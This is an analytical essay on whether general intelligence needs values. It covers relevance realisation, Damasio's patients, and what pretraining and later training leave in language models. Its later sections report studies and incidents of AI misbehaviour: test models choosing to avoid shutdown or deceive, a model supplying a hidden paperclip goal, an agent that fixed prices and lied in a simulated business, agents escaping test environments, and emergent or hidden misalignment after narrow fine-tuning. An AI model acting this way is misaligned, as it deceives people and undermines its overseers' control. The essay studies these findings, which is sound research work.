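The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, had used the same explosion of options to argue that natural selection could not have produced a human mind with only general mechanisms. They define a purely general system as one without any specialised knowledge or procedure to guide it towards a solution. Such a system has to evaluate every alternative it can define, so it would respond too slowly to a threat such as an approaching lion.

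The philosopher Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, objects that a general mechanism can use specialised knowledge. He compares the mind to a library, with one reader and books on many subjects. A reader who knows that snakes are often venomous can leave most options unexamined without a separate device for avoiding snakes. This answers the argument from explosion, which was not about values. The explosion doesn't prove that animals must have specialised mechanisms, though they do seem to have some.

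Cosmides and Tooby have another argument that does concern values. A creature that learns by trial and error needs something to count as an error, and they argue that no single standard works everywhere. Having sex with close relatives is an error, but so is refusing to help them. In trade, the error is being cheated. Samuels answers that a general mechanism could have innate knowledge of all these standards, but he limits such knowledge to representations that are true or false. A creature might know that mating with a sibling leads to fewer healthy offspring and still have no reason to avoid it, unless it cared how many healthy offspring it had. Innate knowledge can limit the combinatorial explosion, but a learner still needs some outcome to count as an error.

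They also argue that nobody could learn some of these standards in one lifetime. By the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when

*C* < *r* × *B*

where *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and *r* is how closely they are related. If helping costs one child and gives the relative three more, it pays for a full brother (½ × 3 = 1.5) but not for a first cousin (⅛ × 3 = 0.375). The helper never sees the effect on later generations, and the brother has an interest in asking for more than the rule allows. Evolution therefore has to build in some of the concern for relatives. This is a good argument that an animal needs particular values if it is to spread its genes. A machine with a different goal wouldn't need them.

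### Relevant to whom?

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, with Lillicrap and Richards, argues in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012) that explaining how minds pick out what is relevant is a problem throughout cognitive science. On Vervaeke's account, an agent does this without a fixed rule, by continually dividing its effort between opposed strategies, such as exploring and exploiting or focusing and diversifying, and shifting the balance according to what is working.

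Vervaeke later wrote *Naturalizing relevance realization* with Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024). They think that account takes too much for granted, because an agent can divide its effort only if it already has goals. They also argue that heuristics, or rules of thumb, cannot solve the problem. To use one, an agent must recognise that its situation resembles earlier ones, which requires having already picked out the relevant features. In their view, whether a feature is relevant depends on whether it helps or hinders the agent's own goals. Organisms have such goals because they must keep rebuilding themselves or die, whereas a machine has only the purposes somebody gives it. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms find what is relevant.

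Their argument conflates two senses of "relevant". Rain is relevant *for* a farmer because she wants a harvest, but it is relevant *to* forecasting the harvest whether or not the forecaster cares. If machines have no goals of their own, nothing may be relevant for them, but they could still judge relevance in the second sense. Jaeger and colleagues allow that an algorithm might superficially mimic judging relevance, but if it reliably picked out the right facts, it would have the ability that general intelligence requires. A proof that no formal theory covers every case wouldn't show that machines do worse than people, who also overlook things that matter.

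### Damasio's patients

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people who seemed to have kept their intelligence but lost their judgement after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. According to Discover's *thinking faster*, they scored in the normal range on standard intelligence tests and could follow the logic of a problem, but their marriages and careers fell apart. When Damasio offered one patient a choice of two dates for his next appointment, the man spent the better part of half an hour listing reasons for and against each.

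Damasio's proposed explanation, in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, is that "marker" signals, which arise in the body along with emotion, influence how people reason and decide by inclining them towards or away from an option. Without these signals, the patient could go on producing considerations for ever. This looks very like Hamlet's problem, and it is the nearest thing to evidence that reasoning doesn't work without feeling.

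The main experimental support is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and try to win as much as they can. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out how the decks pay:

| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
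| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In the original studies, healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* describes measurements of how much the players sweated. The patients sweated more after wins and losses but, unlike healthy players, didn't start sweating more before choosing from a bad deck. The hypothesis is that this early reaction steers people before they can say which decks are bad.

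Critics have challenged both parts of this. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players in more detail and found that those who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so ordinary knowledge might have guided their choices. The order of the cards is also a problem. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards and takes $1,250 on the ninth, so players first learn to like it and then have to change their minds. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks' losses came early, and patients with this kind of damage then did as well as healthy people. The patients' original difficulty may have been giving up a preference they had already formed. The scoring also obscures a preference for frequent wins, because a player who has one will choose both B, which counts as bad, and D, which counts as good.

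The patients' ruined lives are stronger evidence than their card play, but they don't show that intelligence needs emotion. The patients still responded to winning and losing, so they hadn't lost all their values. At most they had lost a link between those values and their choices, in a brain that evolved to depend on it. A different kind of mind could have handled the appointment with a rule such as "if two options still look equal after a minute, toss a coin". This rule assumes that time is worth something, but an agent with any goal that takes time to achieve would have a reason to adopt it.

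### Relevance without a stake

If a target and good beliefs are enough, an agent could get its sense of relevance from a task that someone sets, from patterns in data, or from search methods that suit many goals. In the teacup robot example, the tasks "make tea" and "clean the cupboard" make different facts relevant without changing the robot's lasting preferences. A robot looking for a route can begin with paths that reduce the straight-line distance to its destination, a method that works equally well whether the destination is a river or a rubbish dump.

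In chess, Heylighen's own example, a machine learned what to ignore. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and random play, and its only reward was the result of each game. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Its designers gave it one value, and it learned from practice which moves were worth examining. The same method worked for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

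Language models are a broader case, because they work on many kinds of problems that people set for them. Heylighen grants that they avoid the frame problem. A model goes straight to a few plausible next words instead of listing and scoring every possible answer, and it gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the prediction. By his own account, then, a system that has no drives of its own and takes its goals from users can judge relevance across a very wide range of subjects.

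He nonetheless counts these models as evidence for his side, because they absorbed values from human writing. He has a point, since people had already decided what was worth writing down, and the models inherited billions of those judgements about what matters. But a model can also learn what is relevant from data that doesn't include a judgement about each case. A model trained on weather records will learn that air pressure helps to predict rain and that the day of the week doesn't. Values still come in earlier, because somebody wanted to forecast rain and chose which instruments to install.

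Heylighen also accepts that AI has had impressive results in proving and disproving mathematical conjectures. But he regards mathematics as a closed world, and cites early case studies in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions. Those comparisons don't establish whether values made the difference, since the agents may have lacked experience or information.

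### Any value, or these values?

The argument from relevance doesn't favour one goal over another. Whether a robot counts clouds or collects fruit, its goal makes some facts matter and lets it ignore the rest. Heylighen could reply that a single goal is too crude a filter for a complicated world, and that an agent needs a large, varied set of values. He is probably right that an agent needs many filters. But AlphaZero acquired its filters by learning what led to one result, and it would have acquired different ones if its designers had rewarded a different result.

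The value needn't last either. An agent that always has a task can use that task to judge what is relevant, then drop that standard when the task ends. The argument is stronger when nobody has set a task. Suppose the robot is alone in a new valley with an hour of battery left. It could map the trees, measure the sand or sit still, and no fact about the valley settles which it should do. A drive to gain information would lead it to measure the sand. The robot could do better by predicting which tasks people are likely to set and preparing for those. Most of that work is prediction, but the robot would also have to prefer being ready before any task arrived.

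## What preferences does pretraining leave in a language model, and where do they come from?

Language models can pick out what is relevant without a drive of their own, but they learned to do so from text by people who had drives. Anything else they absorbed from that text is easiest to see in a base model, which has had no training after pretraining. Developers then use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant or agent, and they may have chosen the preferences it appears to have afterward.

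### An objective with no preferred outcome

During pretraining, a model gives every possible next word a probability. It then receives a penalty, called the loss, which depends on the word that actually comes next:

loss = −ln P(next word | text so far)

Suppose the text so far is "The doctor leaned over the bed and", and the model gives "comforted" a probability of 0.5 and "strangled" 0.01. If the next word is "comforted", the loss is 0.69. If it is "strangled", the loss is 4.61, and training makes that word more likely in similar passages. The formula is the same whether the text is a memoir or a crime novel, whether its statements are true or false, and whether the patient recovers or dies.

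The pretraining loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the text. Suppose 90% of writers who begin a sentence the same way go on to condemn cruelty, and 10% excuse it. A model that gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33, while one that gives them equal probabilities predicts worse, with an average loss of 0.69. Pretraining therefore produces a model with many human leanings because the writers had them, even though the training objective doesn't favor any state of the world.

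### Predicting people

Knowing who people are and what they want helps to predict what they will write next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from a base model at the AI company Anthropic. Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David puts his own ambitions first and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent what each of them wanted and knew.

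Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can produce in this way personas. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus, who described language models as simulators in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who described chatbots as role-playing in 2023. On these accounts, the model is like an author, and the preferences belong to its characters.

The assistant that people talk to is one of these characters. A base model can already play this character if its input looks like a transcript of a helpful assistant, because the most likely continuation is more helpful text. Marks and colleagues propose that the model still works this way after post-training, which mainly refines the character.

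Some of their evidence comes from assistants that describe themselves as human. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", although it has never eaten sugar. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. In another test, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but the goal is a cliché in writing about dangerous AI.

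Copied phrases could explain these cases without any model of a character, but evidence from inside the models is harder to explain that way. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its assistant role. The same pattern exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. But Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from pretraining may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

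### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that a model's preferences are much more consistent from one question to the next than might be expected if it only voiced characters. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and required each model to answer only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times and put the options in both orders.

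They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If a parrot has an average utility of 1.0, a kayak 0.4 and both have a variance of 0.18, the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

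These utilities predicted choices better in larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a horse and a horse to a parrot. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

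Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. If asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

The size of such ratios depends partly on the method. The researchers assumed that the utility of *N* lives has the form *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their values of *b*. With *a* = 1, a difference of 2.3 gives a ratio of about 10, and a difference of 3 gives about 20. Modest errors in the fitted utilities can therefore produce large errors in the number of lives.

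The order of the options also affects the answers. On close comparisons, GPT-4o often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then fit much better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models just tended to choose one letter whenever the content didn't determine their answer. A forced choice can't show whether a model finds two outcomes equally good or has never compared them.

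The researchers also translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request and relabelled the options. The resulting utilities correlated strongly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models for which they report these checks. This is good evidence that the ranking as a whole does not depend on the wording. It is weaker evidence about any single comparison, because a list that includes both asteroid strikes and kayaks will produce high correlations even if many of the closer choices change.

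Even a stable, coherent set of utilities might belong to a character the model plays. The same researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each one's choices. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. So one network can produce many different sets of utilities. Coherence shows that a model plays its usual character consistently, and larger models may simply be better at this.

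The main experiments used only chat or instruction-following models, so the results describe systems after post-training. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resembled one another more, and they suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. This is a hypothesis, because they didn't compare the models with their base versions. Some support comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a study of the models that developers train to score an assistant's answers. At the end of training, the highest-scoring words included "Wonder" and "Possibility" in a reward model built on Google's Gemma, and "LOVE" and "LIFE" in one built on Meta's Llama.

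### Putting the question to base models

Base models are hard to give the same kind of test because they have not yet learned to answer questions in a set format. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had to train three base models to reply with the number of an option before studying their answers to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The training examples gave the majority answers of particular groups, such as Democrats or Republicans, so the results show what the models learned from those examples, not what pretraining had left in them.

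Base models continue documents, so researchers can learn more by giving them text to continue. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses unfinished sentences, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measures the probability of each animal as the next word. It averages over 50 such sentences to reduce the effect of any one phrasing. The method reveals a leaning, but "my" could refer to anyone, so a high probability for "dog" may mean only that the model predicts that the writer is a dog lover.

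*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) measures how closely models reproduce the spread of opinion among survey respondents. One test compared base and post-trained versions of the Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The base version came closer to the human answers at every size. But the largest base model did little better than if it had spread its answers evenly over the options, possibly because it was responding to the options' positions. The base models also did better in a test with open answers.

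These results fit the 90–10 example. A base model has absorbed many people's opinions in roughly their actual proportions, rather than one set of opinions of its own. It is neutral between people in the limited sense that it can continue either side's argument, but it isn't neutral in the probabilities it assigns, because some opinions are far more common in its data than others.

### Changing what the text says about AI

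If these leanings come from the text, changing the text should change them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister machines, with other text from the same collection. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

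The researchers then addressed each model as an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was always one that would be useful for many different goals. The researchers had included multiple-choice questions in the training data to make the models familiar with this format, and they averaged the results over both orders of the options.

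The artificial documents covered situations from the questions that came from articles and interviews, but not from the textbook questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| What the model read about AI | Questions covered by the documents | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
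| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good AIs had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations they didn't describe. Those about bad AIs made little difference, and none on the questions they didn't cover. Removing discussion of AI helped less than adding good examples, perhaps because many of the added documents showed an AI considering a harmful action, rejecting it and explaining why. A model trained on almost no text about AI still chose the good action more often than chance. It may have relied on what people approve of in general, or on differences in the wording of the two options.

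Descriptions can change a model's behaviour because the model uses them to predict how a character will act. In an earlier experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model on statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers. Similarly, a model trained on factual claims about how AIs behave can behave as those claims describe when it has to produce an AI's next action.

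The four models were small, and the researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models also only had to make a single choice between two written options, which is far from acting in the world. Still, a fall from 45% to 9% is too large to explain by the wording of the prompts, which the researchers varied. The effects weakened after post-training but did not disappear.

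The change in disposition came with only a small loss of ability. On seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, models whose training data included text about good AIs averaged 45 to 47% after post-training, compared with 49% for the model trained on ordinary text. At this scale, at least, about 1% of the data could greatly change how the assistant character behaves while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact.

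### Pretraining without people

A network may also have built-in biases, such as the bias towards simple patterns that even untrained networks show. We can separate these from what it learns from people by training it on data that no person wrote. Bloem (2025) did this with the output of random programs in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*.

Pure noise would be useless for training because nothing in it is predictable, so Bloem fed random characters through a small neural network with random settings. The network did the same computation at every step, so its output contained repetitions and other regularities. He passed some of this output through further random networks, which added more structure. A transformer then learned to predict the next character in sequences 512 characters long. Since the random networks kept changing, learning patterns specific to any one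 network was little help. The transformer had to learn patterns common to many computations, for example that a character frequent early in a sequence tends to stay frequent.

Bloem tested the trained model on data it had never seen, including strings of correctly paired brackets and strings from simple invented grammars. With 256 possible characters, guessing would take log₂ 256 = 8 bits per character. The model did better than this on all six datasets in the main experiment without further training. On some, but not all, it also beat a simple statistical method that predicts each character from the few before it. Larger models did better. The approach also worked on real data, including human language and computer code, and a model that started this way learned faster from further training and generalised better.

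This depends on Bloem's assumption that the data come from some computation combined with chance, so it is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. The assumption is a very broad bias about what is true. He also had to choose the type of random network and the spread of its settings, which affects the patterns the model is exposed to. None of these choices makes one outcome better than another.

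Other non-human data can help too. Bloem cites work in which pictures of fractals were useful for pretraining an image model. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) cites more recent work, *Self-play pretraining with zero data* by Cowsik and colleagues (2026).

Bloem's model is evidence that a learner can acquire useful, widely applicable biases from data that contain no human values, but not that it could become as capable as current language models this way, since the model has learned nothing about medicine, history or people. To help with most human problems, it would need to learn about people, and much of that knowledge concerns what they want. If it learned this from human writing, it would learn people's attitudes too. The data would then contain values because they describe people, not because prediction requires values.

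### Do absorbed values rule out harmful means?

Heylighen thinks these absorbed attitudes make language models much safer than Bostrom's imagined optimisers. Suppose someone asks a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, and the model has learned a technique for turning living tissue into paperclips. He argues that it would never propose using people as raw material, because it learned which steps are plausible from writers who mostly follow ordinary morality. He puts the probability of such a proposal at zero and extends the argument to harmful means in general.

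He is probably right about that request. If a factory manager asks for a production plan, the usual continuation is about steel wire. But plausibility depends on the kind of document the model is continuing, and people often write about betrayal, fraud and murder. David's lukewarm reference was a plausible continuation because people sometimes put ambition before friendship. Heylighen acknowledges that a model might have been trained on commentaries on Bostrom's example, and the secret goal that Claude Opus 4 supplied suggests how much such text can matter.

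The base models that Tice and colleagues trained are more direct evidence. The one trained on ordinary web text chose actions such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown in 45% of the situations covered by the documents. Its data included human morality, but also many stories about AIs that don't follow it. Heylighen's argument depends on a model applying the values people express for themselves to the character it is playing, but writers expect different behaviour from different characters.

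Post-trained models can also adopt harmful means. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. In 2026, AI companies also disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Heylighen accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might come up with a plan to blackmail the user's boss, and he expects guardrails to prevent this. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim, because guardrails would be unnecessary if absorbed values already excluded such plans.

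Even if each step an agent takes is very unlikely to be harmful, the risk adds up over many steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously harmful, the chance of at least one such step in 1,000 would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or nearly 10%. Training an agent to succeed at its task can also raise that chance if harmful shortcuts work. The values a model absorbs in pretraining make many harmful means less likely, but they don't make them practically impossible.

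### Which of these dispositions act as goals?

Under the working test, a disposition acts as a goal to the extent that the system keeps pursuing an outcome when its circumstances change. The opinions that base models reproduce don't pass this test. A model that completes "My favorite animal is the" with "dog" doesn't pursue any outcome involving dogs, and a different opening to the document will lead it to write "cat" instead.

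Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, but it never rewards a model for making the next word easier to predict, because that word is already in the document, whatever the model predicts. If accuracy were a goal, a model writing its own text might fill it with repetition to make the next word predictable.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' preferences and found that larger models rate some situations according to how much they value the likely results, as if the situations were means to those ends. For example, a model might rate working hard according to how likely it is to bring a promotion. The ratings fitted this pattern much less well when the researchers assumed unrealistic consequences, such as hard work making promotion less likely. But people rate hard work in much the same way, so a model could have learned both ratings from human writing without basing one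 on the other. A better test would be to convince the model that hard work no longer leads to promotion and see whether its rating of hard work falls. We would also need to let the model act, because stating a preference for an outcome doesn't show that it would try another way to bring it about if the first failed.

The characters can pass more of the test. If the story continued and Linda found another referee, the model could easily write a new scheme for David. He would then be pursuing the job by new means, though only in the text. When a character controls real tools, the model can actually carry out the scheme it writes. In the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 found its own means to profit, but somebody had given it that goal, so the result doesn't show what it would pursue without an assigned task.

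Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything apart from the characters has goals. On one view, the model is an alien creature that plays the assistant for its own reasons. On another, it is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. They don't claim to know how fully the characters explain what assistants do.

The leaning that Tice and colleagues changed is an expectation about how AIs behave, and it responded to evidence as an expectation should. But it also determines what the system does whenever it plays an AI character. In a base model, this influence ends when the document shifts to someone else. A system that always plays the same AI would always act on that expectation, and any goals that came with the character would last as long as the character did.

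## Do a learner's biases decide which goals later training gives it?

Post-training can give a model new goals by rewarding what it does, but the rewarded behavior usually fits more than one goal. In the forest where sugar always lay under red rocks, a robot that sought sugar would have earned the same reward on every trip as one that sought red rocks. The learner's inductive bias therefore has to determine which goal the training produces.

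### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still crossed unfamiliar levels skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end.

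Reaching the end looks like a goal by the working test, because the agents got round new obstacles to do it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal instead of the intended one when the substitute is easier to learn. It may be easier because it depends on simpler features or ones that the network's design favours, or because it provides more frequent feedback. For example, "move right" is simpler than "find the coin, wherever it is".

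More varied training reduces the influence of the bias. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere. But a bias can survive some contrary evidence. In a maze game, agents that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

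An agent that misses the coin might just be playing badly. To check for this in similar experiments, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scored agents on the substitute goal. Agents that did badly on the intended goal could still do well on the substitute, although nobody had used it as a reward.

### What survives a change of goal

Developers usually train a modern AI system in several stages, so its biases at each stage include what it learned in earlier ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in small mazes. Twelve learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned to reach one object and then a second. The researchers had each agent choose between two objects in 276 combinations, most of which it had never seen.

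The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. After training on a second goal, agents still valued features of their first. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the new feature less than they would have without the overlap.

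Brown and Young reproduce much of this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises that sum to a fixed target. In a simplified version, each feature's value changes by

change = (target − current value of the object) × *s*² / Σ *s*²

where *s* is how readily the network learns about that feature, and the sum covers the object's features. To see the effect, we can invent some numbers. Let the target be 5, *s* be 1 for colours and 2 for shapes, and all values start at zero. An agent trains on red crosses and then on red rings:

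| Feature | Value after red crosses | Value after red rings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.8 |
| Cross | 4 | 4 |
| Ring | 0 | 3.2 |

The agent now values a red ring at 5, as the second stage required, but a red cross at 5.8. It would pass every test on its latest task but still tend to choose the red cross, its old goal, if both were present. In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. The model predicted the behaviour of agents trained in two stages even when the researchers had fitted it only to agents trained in one stage.

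Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So we can't assume that neural networks generally favour either feature. Both studies used small networks in simple games, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once.

Designers who know a learner's starting bias can adjust its training to allow for it. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which an agent's new bias is a compromise between its old one and its training. Suppose a robot takes four more pieces of fruit than its owner wants, and training moves it halfway towards whatever amount the trainer prescribes. Prescribing the right amount would leave the robot taking two too many, so the trainer should prescribe four too few. Gao and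 Wolitzky find that over-correcting in this way is often best, but that a trainer who plans for the worst case may do better to correct less, or not to train at all.

### Rewards that contain no information

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Shao and colleagues (2025) with first showing that some language models can get better at mathematics even when the reward gives no useful guidance. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model, and tested it on the MATH-500 problem set. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by about 29 percentage points, rewarding particular wrong answers by about 24, and rewarding answers at random by about 21. Models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families often gained nothing from the wrong-answer and random rewards.

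Shao and colleagues traced the difference to a tendency from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem by writing computer code, although it can't run the code, and it is more accurate when it does. The share of its answers that contained code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with bad rewards. The other models either lacked this tendency or didn't benefit from it.

Random rewards have no obvious way to strengthen a habit. The training method samples several answers to a question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If a coin flip decides each score, the method should weaken an answer as often as it strengthens it. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping, a limit on the size of each update, favours what the model already does. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead concludes that such training mainly changes how widely the model's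 choices are spread, and that the model learns nothing from the rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) objects that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. The model could often complete a MATH-500 question word for word when given only the beginning. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* likewise argues that bad rewards activate memorised shortcuts. But the paper treats a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly after, which assumes part of what the paper is trying to show.

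*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its own training problems don't come from the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That helps only if the list is complete, and it doesn't show that the MATH-500 questions were new to the model. The leak makes the original scores poor evidence of better reasoning. But on either explanation, the gains came from something the model learned in pretraining, because random rewards contain no information about code or the right answers. These experiments tested habits and abilities, not goals, but they show how much of a training result can come from the model instead of the reward.

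### One set of examples, several values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) directly tested how earlier learning affects values. They trained one copy of a Llama base model on artificial documents that explained an assistant's taste in cheese by its preference for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same taste by a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

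The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. The earlier documents therefore determined which value the later training strengthened. The researchers repeated the training four times, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But the models only stated preferences, and the experiment doesn't show that they would act on them.

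A model's existing biases can also turn narrow training into a broad change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which an assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the user in the training conversations had asked for the same flawed code for a security class.

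The characters a model learns in pretraining can explain why the same code could have such different effects. Suppose the model starts out treating a generally malicious character as ten times as probable as one who sabotages code but is otherwise kind. Both would write the flawed code, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay at ten to one however many examples are used in training. When the request comes from a security class, the code could also be the work of a helpful assistant doing what the user asked. The numbers are invented, and the example is simpler than the real case, in which the model behaved badly only some of the time.

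It also suggests that a model doesn't store its dispositions as a separate rule for each situation, since training on code changed its opinions about humanity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that this kind of training strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with disreputable characters. They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by changing that pattern. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the individual neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

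Shared storage would explain why a small dataset can change so much behaviour. It also offers some hope of repair, and Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect. But good behaviour on ordinary tests doesn't show that the disposition has gone. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Misalignment* that common remedies can leave it hidden until some feature of the context triggers it.

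### Falling back on pretraining

Fine-tuned models can also move back towards their earlier behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) measures this by how well a model can compress text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to encode it, so the compression rate shows how well the model has learned that kind of text. The researchers adjust this rate to compare datasets.

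"Language Models Resist Alignment" reports that when an aligned model was trained on something else, its compression of each earlier dataset changed by an amount inversely related to that dataset's size. If this were simple inverse proportion, and pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as alignment training, compression of the alignment data would change 1,000 times as much as compression of the pretraining data. The paper calls this effect elasticity and reports that it grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. The theory relies on an assumption about how data are distributed that still needs testing, and cost prevented the team from following the effect through the whole of training. "Resist" is a strong word, because the model doesn't return to its old behaviour by itself, but further training can undo alignment more easily than it undoes pretraining.

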